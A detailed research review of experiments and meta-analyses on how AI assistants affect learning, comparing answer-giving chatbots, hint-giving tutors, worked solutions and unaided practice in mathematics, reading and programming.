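| The benefit appears when people work unaided | The person later does the task without the assistant | Likely for exams, unlikely for one-off tasks | Nothing is gained where the task is never done alone |

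An assistant that never gives the answer leaves stuck users without a correction, and users who solve the problem make the same attempt whether or not the assistant would eventually have told them. Never giving the answer could still be better if people try less hard when they know it is coming. Asher and colleagues' tutor gave the answer after six replies if the person hadn't found it, and people still reached the correct equation after 64% of their errors. They may not have known that the tutor would eventually tell them, so this is only weak evidence that expecting the answer doesn't reduce effort.

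Novices probably don't always need full solutions. Everyone in that experiment had just failed a similar problem, and guided questions that split the problem into manageable parts served them at least as well as a full explanation. Asking a beginner for the whole solution with no help is riskier. To avoid that, an assistant has to identify beginners, which even purpose-built tutors often don't try to do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that only 20 included an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state.

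The prediction that users will underrate the method is the least secure, because Asher and colleagues found the opposite. Compared with people who got explanations, those who went through the guided questions spent nearly twice as long on the session, yet found it less frustrating and felt better prepared. There are still good reasons to expect users to underrate the method. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) warns that even good explanations can leave people believing they understand more than they do. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the features students rate highly, such as immediate answers, may be the ones that undermine learning.

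Two differences may explain this. Everyone in that experiment had to try first, so it compared kinds of help after an attempt rather than comparing an attempt with being told the answer. The tutor also helped most people reach a correct answer, whereas Roediger and Karpicke's students got no feedback. People may dislike being left to struggle more than making an effort.

Few studies have tested any of these predictions over time. Of the studies Adak and colleagues reviewed, ten directly measured how much people learned, and only one met their standard for evidence of transfer or delayed retention.

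### Is the attempt worth the time?

Even when an attempt improves memory, it takes time that the user could spend on something else. A simple test illustrates the trade-off. An attempt pays for itself if

Δp × n × s > c,

where Δp is the gain in the probability of recalling the answer later, n is the number of later uses, s is the number of minutes saved each time the person can recall it, and c is the number of minutes the attempt costs.

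Suppose Δp is 0.14, the gain after a week in Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment. Suppose also, using invented figures, that recalling the answer saves 5 minutes and the attempt takes 2. Each later use then saves an average of 0.14 × 5, or 0.7 minutes, so the attempt saves time overall if the answer is needed at least three times.

Changing the assumptions can change the answer a lot:

| Illustrative case | Δp | Minutes saved per use | Minutes the attempt costs | Uses needed |
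|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.14 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but an assistant can supply the answer again in 30 seconds | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2 | 29 |
| A single fact, with a five-second guess | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Guided correction of an error | 0.09 | 5 | 2.1 | 5 |

The third row uses the gain that Vaughn and colleagues found for general knowledge. The last row uses figures from Asher and colleagues, whose guided group spent about two extra minutes per problem and scored nine percentage points higher on similar questions. This nine-point gain is a rough stand-in for Δp, because it comes from partial-credit scores on a test taken the same day.

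The second row shows how a good assistant weakens the case for trying first. If people will always have the assistant available, they lose only half a minute when they forget the method, and it takes 29 uses to recover the time spent on a two-minute attempt. The case is much stronger for someone who will have to work without the assistant. The calculation leaves out the marks a student loses by forgetting the method in an exam, and the value of knowing enough to notice when the assistant is wrong.

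The formula uses a constant gain, although memories fade and each successful recall can strengthen them. It is also easier to apply to facts than to methods. For the fractions pupil, Δp would have to be the gain in the chance of solving a new problem, and in the experiments with worked examples this gain was close to zero. If it is zero, no number of later uses will make the attempt worthwhile.

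## What can people do alone after an AI has given them answers?

People who got answers from an AI can usually do somewhat less alone than people who did the same work without AI. In randomized experiments on fractions, reading and programming, people who could get answers from an AI scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower when they later had to work alone. There are exceptions, such as college students who used ChatGPT while studying for a fixed time and learned slightly more than students who studied without it. Most of these tests came within minutes of practice, so there is much less evidence about lasting learning.

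### Fractions with and without an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, including (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The other group had no assistant. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

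Anyone who submitted a wrong answer during practice saw the correct solution, whether or not they had the AI. The people working alone were therefore in much the same position as users of an attempt-first assistant. This makes the experiment more relevant to design than one whose comparison group got no feedback.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Effect size (d) | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI earlier |
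|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems. But people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI, so the group without AI had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began.

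The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and using those scores to decide whom to keep. The researchers removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar before the test. The gap shrank to six points but was still unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

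The better estimate is six points, a small effect. But it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes, and the experiment can't show whether it would grow, shrink or disappear with months of use.

### Did people learn less, or give up sooner?

Participants could skip any problem, which then counted as unsolved, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. In the first experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower and its skip rate was 9 points higher, so skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in solve rates. In the second, skipping could explain about three points of the six-point gap, but the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Pupils in an exam have more reason to keep trying, so the loss might be smaller there.

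The reading experiment also suggests that effort matters. People answered five practice questions about pairs of short texts, with or without GPT-5, and then three questions about new texts without it. Reduced effort seems a likelier cause of the 13-point gap than lost reading skill, because remembering earlier answers couldn't help with the new texts and five questions are very little practice in reading. All the questions had a similar format, though, so the people who practiced without GPT-5 may have become better at answering them.

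Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow. People who haven't worked alone may also not know what they can do without help. The experiments didn't test either explanation. If the main problem is that people become less willing to keep trying, an assistant could harm even users who already know the method and have nothing new to learn from practice.

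### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had mainly used it.

| Reported use of the AI | People | Solved at the end | Change from the easy problems | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
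| No AI available | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, so the table can't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who ignored the AI (third row) practised in much the same way as those who never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher. Ignoring the AI wouldn't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

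The groups scored similarly on the easy problems at the start, which is some reassurance that they were comparable. But three one-step problems are weak evidence of who will persevere with a three-step problem.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) also let people choose how to use the AI. It tested how well software developers learned Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code, with and without AI. According to an account published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly. They had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio. As in the fractions experiments, one group had an assistant that could give them the correct answer on request, in this case working code, but these participants knew that a quiz would follow.

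The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67% (d = 0.74). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant might have saved them.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People coding by hand had run into more errors, including errors with the concepts the quiz covered, and had to fix them. The AI group mostly missed that practice. Finding errors also matters outside the quiz, because someone who relies on AI-written code needs to be able to tell when it is wrong.

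Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
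| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People in the last three rows did about as well as those who coded by hand. The highest score came from people who got the answer first and asked questions afterwards, which would fit the earlier finding that students can learn from a bottom-out hint if they stop to think about it. But that group had only two people. Better programmers may also ask better questions, and Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

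### Does the loss last?

The longest delay before a test was in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025, *Social Sciences & Humanities Open*). In this experiment, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, and half were told to use only textbooks, articles, notes and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, they took a surprise multiple-choice test without help. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85 (d = 0.68).

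Several problems weaken this evidence of a lasting loss. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, although similar numbers dropped out of each group. Nobody checked whether the second group had avoided AI. Each student had prepared one randomly assigned topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so many questions probably concerned material the student hadn't researched. There was also no test straight after the talks, so the result could reflect either faster forgetting or less learning in the first place. Barcaui's forgetting curves don't settle this, because they start both groups at 100% for illustration.

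The ChatGPT users also reported spending less time studying, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 1.1 points to 0.65, which was still unlikely to be due to chance. The adjustment is only approximate because ChatGPT itself probably caused much of the difference in study time. The full gap may be more relevant to a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use it.

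Evidence from ordinary coursework points the same way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics questions that students can easily hand to an AI with AI-resistant questions. After ChatGPT's release, students began finishing the first kind faster in unsupervised work, but not in supervised work. On supervised tests, their odds of answering those questions correctly fell by 25% over eleven quarters, relative to the AI-resistant questions. For a question that 70% of students once answered correctly, this would mean a drop to about 64%. The uncertainty range for the fall in odds is 2% to 44%. The study had no random assignment and inferred AI use from patterns in the data, so something else that affected the two kinds of question differently could explain part of the change.

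### Writing a memory aid or copying one

None of these experiments isolates the generation effect, because a person who gets an answer from an AI may also spend less time on the problem, see fewer errors and lose interest. *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?* (Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi, 2026) came closer with a simple laboratory task. People learned random five-letter acronyms, such as TKLRA, using memory aids such as "tall kings love red apples". They made up their own aids for some acronyms, and for others they typed out an aid written by ChatGPT and studied each word.

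People did worse on both recognition and cued recall when ChatGPT had written the aid than when they had written it themselves. In the first experiment they worked at their own pace, so they could have spent longer on their own aids. The second experiment allowed equal time for both kinds, and people still did worse with ChatGPT's. They typed the words in both conditions, so typing alone can't explain the result.

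This is the most direct evidence that the generation effect holds when a language model supplies the alternative. But the conference abstract gives no effect sizes, and the same people both wrote and copied aids, a design that has roughly doubled the effect in other experiments. People writing their own aids could also choose words that meant something to them, which isn't possible when a problem has one right answer. The result also need not be specific to AI, since an aid written by another person might have been just as hard to remember.

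### An experiment in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. Everyone got an introductory text. Students in a randomly chosen half of the computer rooms could also use ChatGPT and other AI tools, and about 70% of them did.

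On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, their advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). The essays they wrote without AI that week were also better, by 0.24 SD.

Some students broke the rules on the first test, more often in the group allowed AI. Excluding them reduced the immediate effect to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating then can't explain the later results.

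One likely reason AI helped here, but not with fractions or code, is that students were not tested on the task it could do for them. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 could do exactly the task that people later had to do alone. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay, but the multiple-choice test covered the topic. Students with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Study time also matters. Both groups at Middlebury studied for about the same time, whereas Barcaui's ChatGPT users stopped much sooner.

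Results also differed by how students used the AI. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no such advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. As in the other studies, students chose their own approach, so this comparison doesn't show that the approach caused the results.

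Contractor and Reyes also cite conflicting results from workplaces. For example, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Unlike a worked example, a finished draft may not show a beginner why each passage is there.

### Why do meta-analyses report such large benefits?

Most published meta-analyses conclude that generative AI helps students. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies and found an average benefit of g = 0.50. It lists six earlier meta-analyses, whose average effects on learning ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. At face value, these figures suggest that the losses with fractions and code are exceptions.

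The main difficulty is what the studies counted as learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticizes a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues (average effect g = 0.70) for treating better performance as better learning. In some of the underlying studies, students still had ChatGPT during the final test. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) audited those studies in *Color Me Confounded* and created a separate category for such cases. If performance with AI counted as learning, the people who used GPT-5 on fractions would have been a success, because they solved more problems than the others until they lost access to it.

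Other outcomes weren't tests. Microsoft (2025), in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, points out that the measures of higher-order thinking in Deng and colleagues' analysis were students' self-reports. Fan and colleagues' average includes motivation and attitudes. Their estimate for mastery of specific knowledge and skills, which is closer to what the fractions pupil needs, was lower, at 0.36.

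Lawson and colleagues also checked whether students with and without ChatGPT had received the same kinds of teaching, practice and study time. In studies that favoured ChatGPT, the groups often differed in some way besides ChatGPT use, and the reports often left out details needed to judge whether the groups were comparable. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other has no help, the first group might do better because it had help, whatever the source. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *ChatGPT in education* that such flaws could make the published averages too low as well as too high.

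Selective publication probably inflates the averages further. Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme variation between studies. The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* quotes their conclusion that a benefit is plausible but that the evidence doesn't justify specific advice to schools. The largest of the well-known estimates, Wang and Fan's g = 0.87, is no longer usable because the publisher retracted the paper in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* also reports that the effect disappeared after correction for publication bias.

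Some narrower analyses are more modest:

- In mathematics, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found an average of 0.31 from 15 studies in the first version of a meta-analysis that they update regularly. With 21 studies, the estimate rose to 0.42, with a range from 0.13 to 0.72.
- In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 0.14 from ten studies, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47. It suggests that results may depend on whether students kept the AI during the test.
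- Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes chose for comparison with their own, the average was 0.19 SD.

None of these averages shows how many studies tested students both without AI and after a delay. Fan and colleagues compared results by subject, length of teaching, teaching method and other features, but not by whether students had AI during the test or how long after practice they took it. Lawson and colleagues marked which tests students took with ChatGPT but didn't record the delay. The nearest available count comes from Adak and colleagues, who found only one study of AI tutoring that met their standard for evidence of transfer or delayed retention. The average effect could therefore be positive even if students did worse on later tests without AI.

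## Do AI tutors that give hints instead of answers improve learning?

Students usually learn more from an AI tutor that gives hints than from one that gives answers. In two trials that compared such versions of the same model, students with the hinting version scored higher on an exam they took without AI. Hinting tutors have shown less advantage over ordinary ways of practising. Turkish high-school students did no better with one than with their books and notes. In a trial with American middle-school pupils, those whose tutor guided them through their mistakes scored about three percentage points higher a week later than those whose software showed them the worked solution. That difference could be due to chance.

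### Hints, answers or a textbook

The best-known trial appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. Each session had three parts:

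1. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems. Only this part differed between groups.
3. Students took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. One group practised with only course books and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Its prompt contained the current problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but a much longer prompt.

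An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts. GPT Tutor had to ask students what they had done so far and where they were stuck before it helped, and then reveal as little as possible at first. It could confirm a correct answer but never give the full solution. In this report's terms, it was both attempt-first and answer-withholding. A student who typed "What is the answer?" would usually get the solution from GPT Base and a question from GPT Tutor.

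| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

In relative terms, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with books and notes, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, a difference of five percentage points or about 0.2 standard deviations. The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same as the group without AI. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from about three percentage points lower to two points higher, so GPT Tutor probably had no large benefit on the exam.

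GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged, so a school that looked only at practice would have overestimated its benefit. Students also overestimated how well they had done. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. The laboratory research suggested that people would underrate a method that makes them work, but the GPT Tutor students overrated one, perhaps because it had helped them get so many practice problems right.

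Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, spent 13% more time with the tool, and over the four sessions increasingly offered their own answers or asked for help with a step. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students with GPT Base a good reason to copy. Students who practise for no credit might copy less.

### Did withholding the answer make the difference?

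For every problem, GPT Tutor's prompt included information that GPT Base lacked, namely at least one correct solution, a list of common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. In one problem, students had to find the line through a given point parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers warned in their notes that some students would take the slope to be 2, and told the model to point out that the equation wasn't yet in a form that shows the slope.

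GPT Base had to solve each problem itself. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in the reasoning, not the arithmetic. The trial therefore compared a tutor that withheld answers and had reliable information with one that gave answers and was wrong about half the time, so the difference in exam scores can't by itself show how much withholding answers contributed.

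A further analysis gives some indication. GPT Base was more accurate on some problems than on others, so the researchers could estimate how its errors affected students' scores. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, their estimates imply these differences from the group without AI:

| Tool | Practice problem | Matching exam problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 36 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
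| GPT Tutor | 34 points higher | 2.9 points higher |

With accuracy equalized this way, the two tools raised practice scores by about the same amount. GPT Tutor's large lead in practice scores therefore seems to have come mostly from its correct solutions. The gap on the exam didn't close, which suggests wrong answers were not the main reason GPT Base's users learned less. But each exam estimate is compatible with no effect, so this is weak evidence for withholding answers.

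Bastani and colleagues also checked whether GPT Base had misled students. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Both results suggest that many students copied answers without reading the working. If so, the trial provides little evidence about students who study a correct solution carefully, as people do in experiments on worked examples.

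Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems than GPT-4 did. By the estimates above, an accurate answer-first assistant would have raised practice scores much more than GPT Base did, but would not have improved exam scores.

It is also unclear why GPT Tutor did no better than books and notes. Researchers who later ran a larger trial in the United States suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them answers. But the growing number of messages per problem doesn't fit that explanation well. Another possibility is that students with only a textbook already had to produce every step themselves, so a tutor that made students do the same added little.

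### Changing the instructions to the same model

In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, Li, Liu and Ye (2026) tested a simpler change. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of that paper, the trial involved 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. The students practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or ChatGPT with an added prompt of about 200 words. The prompt instructed the model to help students break the problem down and to supply essential background knowledge, but not to give the final answer.

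Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher in practice than those with a search engine but 4.2 points lower on a pencil-and-paper exam. Those with the guiding version scored 9.2 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group and 13.4 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. The review reports that the benefit persisted in an assessment some weeks later but doesn't give its size.

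This is better evidence for withholding than the Turkish trial because both versions used the same model and differed only in the added prompt. But that prompt also had the model teach background knowledge, which could explain why this tutor beat the search engine when GPT Tutor only matched a textbook. Students also spent 49% longer on each problem with the guiding version, or about half a minute more. When researchers fixed the total practice time in the Dutch vocabulary experiments, hints had no advantage over answers. Time alone may not explain the result here, because students who spent longer with standard ChatGPT didn't do better on the exam. But students chose how long to spend, so that comparison is only suggestive.

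The guiding version helped most when students already knew more about the course, as the theory of desirable difficulties would predict. The average gain may therefore not apply to beginners. Students rated the guiding version as more useful, yet the standard version got 12.9% more use.

Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. Four of them raised later test scores:

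- GPT Tutor, compared with GPT Base, by 0.18 standard deviations
- written guidance on how to use the AI, by 0.22
- a requirement to take notes, by 0.13 to 0.14
- a structured sequence of prompts, by 0.78

In the other two, a scaffolded tutor tested by Bassner and colleagues (2026) led to about the same knowledge gains as ChatGPT, and written guidance tested by Franco and colleagues (2026) stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores. So a design can reduce copying without getting students to do the thinking that copying replaced. Most of the six changed what learners had to do. Bastani's and Bassner's trials clearly changed how the tutor replied, and they had different results.

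### After a mistake, guidance or a worked solution?

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tutor with worked solutions shown just after a pupil had tried a problem and failed. Such a solution is much harder to beat than a bare answer, because the pupil both attempts the problem and sees a full correction. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one class period in March 2026 on a mathematics program called NUMI and took a short test about a week later.

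All pupils had the same instructional videos and practice problems, with immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution when they made a mistake. For pupils with the tutor, a first mistake led to a step-by-step walkthrough of the problem, and after later mistakes they alternated between reviewing the solution and another guided walkthrough. They could also sometimes press a "Help me get started" button, which offered two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception. For 7/8 − 1/2, the options might be to find a common denominator or to subtract the numerators and denominators separately.

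NUMI's tutor was designed to give hints first and avoid giving answers directly, though pupils who kept making mistakes did see solutions. Both groups normally tried a problem before seeing any solution, so the trial shows what guided help adds after an attempt but doesn't show whether the attempt itself helps.

The researchers also required half of the pupils, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on, which they call a mastery rule. They expected this rule to make the tutor more useful, because a pupil who got the answer to one problem without understanding it would still have to solve the next ones.

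The tutor slowed pupils down. Without the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. With the rule, they completed nearly three fewer. But they recovered better from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely than those without it to get the next question right after a mistake. They also needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, though it took them almost three minutes longer.

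These recovery figures probably overstate the benefit of the walkthroughs somewhat. The tutor also affected who made mistakes, so the pupils being compared were no longer quite alike. Some had also used the help button on the next question. After accounting for use of the button, Oreopoulos and colleagues found no clear advantage in recovering from a mistake on the first question, but they still found an advantage of about six points after a mistake on the second.

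A week later, the benefit was small. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it. If the tutor had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, as expected if what the tutor taught was specific to the practised topic. Without the mastery rule, the tutor's effect was close to zero.

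Three points is a small gain, and most pupils still got the question wrong. But practising the first exercise without the tutor or the mastery rule had raised scores on such questions by only about four points. By that comparison, the tutor's contribution would be substantial for a single class period, if it is real.

The three-point result also calls for caution because it comes from a narrower comparison than the planned main outcome. The researchers' analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), defined that outcome as each pupil's score on practised topics minus their score on unpractised ones. By that measure, the tutor's extra benefit under the mastery rule was 0.04 of a question out of two, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Oreopoulos and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the narrower comparison, since nearly every pupil reached the first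 exercise, while the tutor's slower pace kept some from the second. Still, looking at several comparisons makes it easier to find one that nearly reaches significance.

Slow loading may have hidden part of the tutor's benefit. The website was slow early in the week, and the tutor had to communicate with the site more often than the ordinary program did. The estimates were more favourable to the tutor when pupils had shorter waits.

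The mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three problems right in a row by almost 29 percentage points, but by itself it didn't improve scores a week later. Some pupils may have got three in a row through luck or familiarity with similar problems. This matters for any assistant that decides when a user is ready to move on, because a pupil who gets three fraction problems right in ten minutes may not be able to solve a fourth the next week.

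### Tutoring by conversation

Written hints are easy to provide, so an AI tutor should have to outperform them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tested whether conversation helps pupils more than written hints do. LearnLM is a Google model trained further for teaching. The seven-week trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

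Pupils in this study also had to try first, because they got help only after answering a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint about the misconception behind their answer and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check. LearnLM's prompt included the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to ask guiding questions that didn't reveal the answer.

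| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65% | 91% | 93% | 33% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 87% | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| First question in the next unit | 56% | 61% | 66% | 25% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because it shows how pupils did on a new topic before they got help with it. Pupils did ten points better after LearnLM than after written hints, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at over 99.9%. Pupils did 5.5 points better after LearnLM than after human tutoring, but the range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM may be no better than human tutors.

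The result can't show whether AI tutors should withhold answers, because no group got the solution as its standard help. It also doesn't show what LearnLM would do unsupervised, although the human tutors sent 76% of its drafts with at most two characters changed, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

The edits the tutors did make are more informative for designers. About 44% of them adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor said the model would ask pupils who had the right answer to explore why it was right, even when they knew what they were doing and wanted to leave. Without a tutor to step in, some of those pupils might have given up on the session. Hinting therefore has a limit that isn't visible in exam averages, and an assistant has to recognize when another question will no longer help.

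### Trials that can't settle the question of withholding

Several other encouraging trials compared AI tutoring with something quite different from an answer-giving chatbot.

- Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in college physics, and the AI tutor came out ahead. The comparison changed the teacher, the setting and the pace all at once. As Contractor and Reyes note, students could also choose how long to spend, so the trial can show that a well-designed AI lesson can compete with a good class, but not which feature of the lesson was responsible.
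- Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to human tutors, who can use, edit or regenerate them. In a trial with about 1,000 elementary-school pupils, described in Stanford's SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had it. The gain was up to nine points with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool were ten points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and Oreopoulos and colleagues add that they were less likely to give answers away. This is consistent with a benefit from withholding, but the tool changed several of the tutors' habits together.
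- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, with 274 people. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by about 2% with none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' was not statistically significant. The trial shows that help is better than no help.
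- Rori, a mathematics chatbot on WhatsApp, gives hints first and a worked solution if the pupil is still stuck. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* reports an effect of 0.36 in a trial with about 1,000 pupils at eleven schools in Ghana. Rori was an addition to normal schooling, so the gain could come from extra practice as much as from the order of hints and solutions.

The same uncertainty applies to the study modes in commercial chatbots, which are probably the hinting tutors available to the most people today. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer. Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding along the way. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated these modes systematically in live classrooms.

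The LearnLM trial is the closest evidence above for Guided Learning, because Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. But in the trial, a human tutor checked every message from LearnLM, and Eedi provided it with a diagnosis of each pupil's mistake. A pupil who opens Guided Learning at home has neither, and can switch to an ordinary chat when the questions become tiresome. The trials in Turkey and China are relevant to Study Mode because, like Study Mode, they used a general model with instructions to guide students. But in Turkey, a teacher and a staff member made sure that students didn't open anything else.

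### How long after practice did researchers test?

The table groups the main comparisons by what the hinting or guiding tutor was tested against. The trials used different tests, so a point in one trial isn't equivalent to a point in another.

| Trial | Comparison group | Delay before the test | Result for the hinting tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 that gave answers | None; same session | 5 points higher |
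| Bastani and colleagues | Books and notes | None; same session | No difference |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Standard ChatGPT | Exam after practice; a benefit also reported weeks later | 13.4 points higher |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Search engine | Exam after practice; a benefit also reported weeks later | 9.2 points higher |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Worked solution after each mistake | About one week | 3 points higher under the mastery rule, p = 0.065 |
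| LearnLM and Eedi | Written hints | Next study unit | 10 points higher |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Human tutors | Next study unit | 5.5 points higher, possibly chance |

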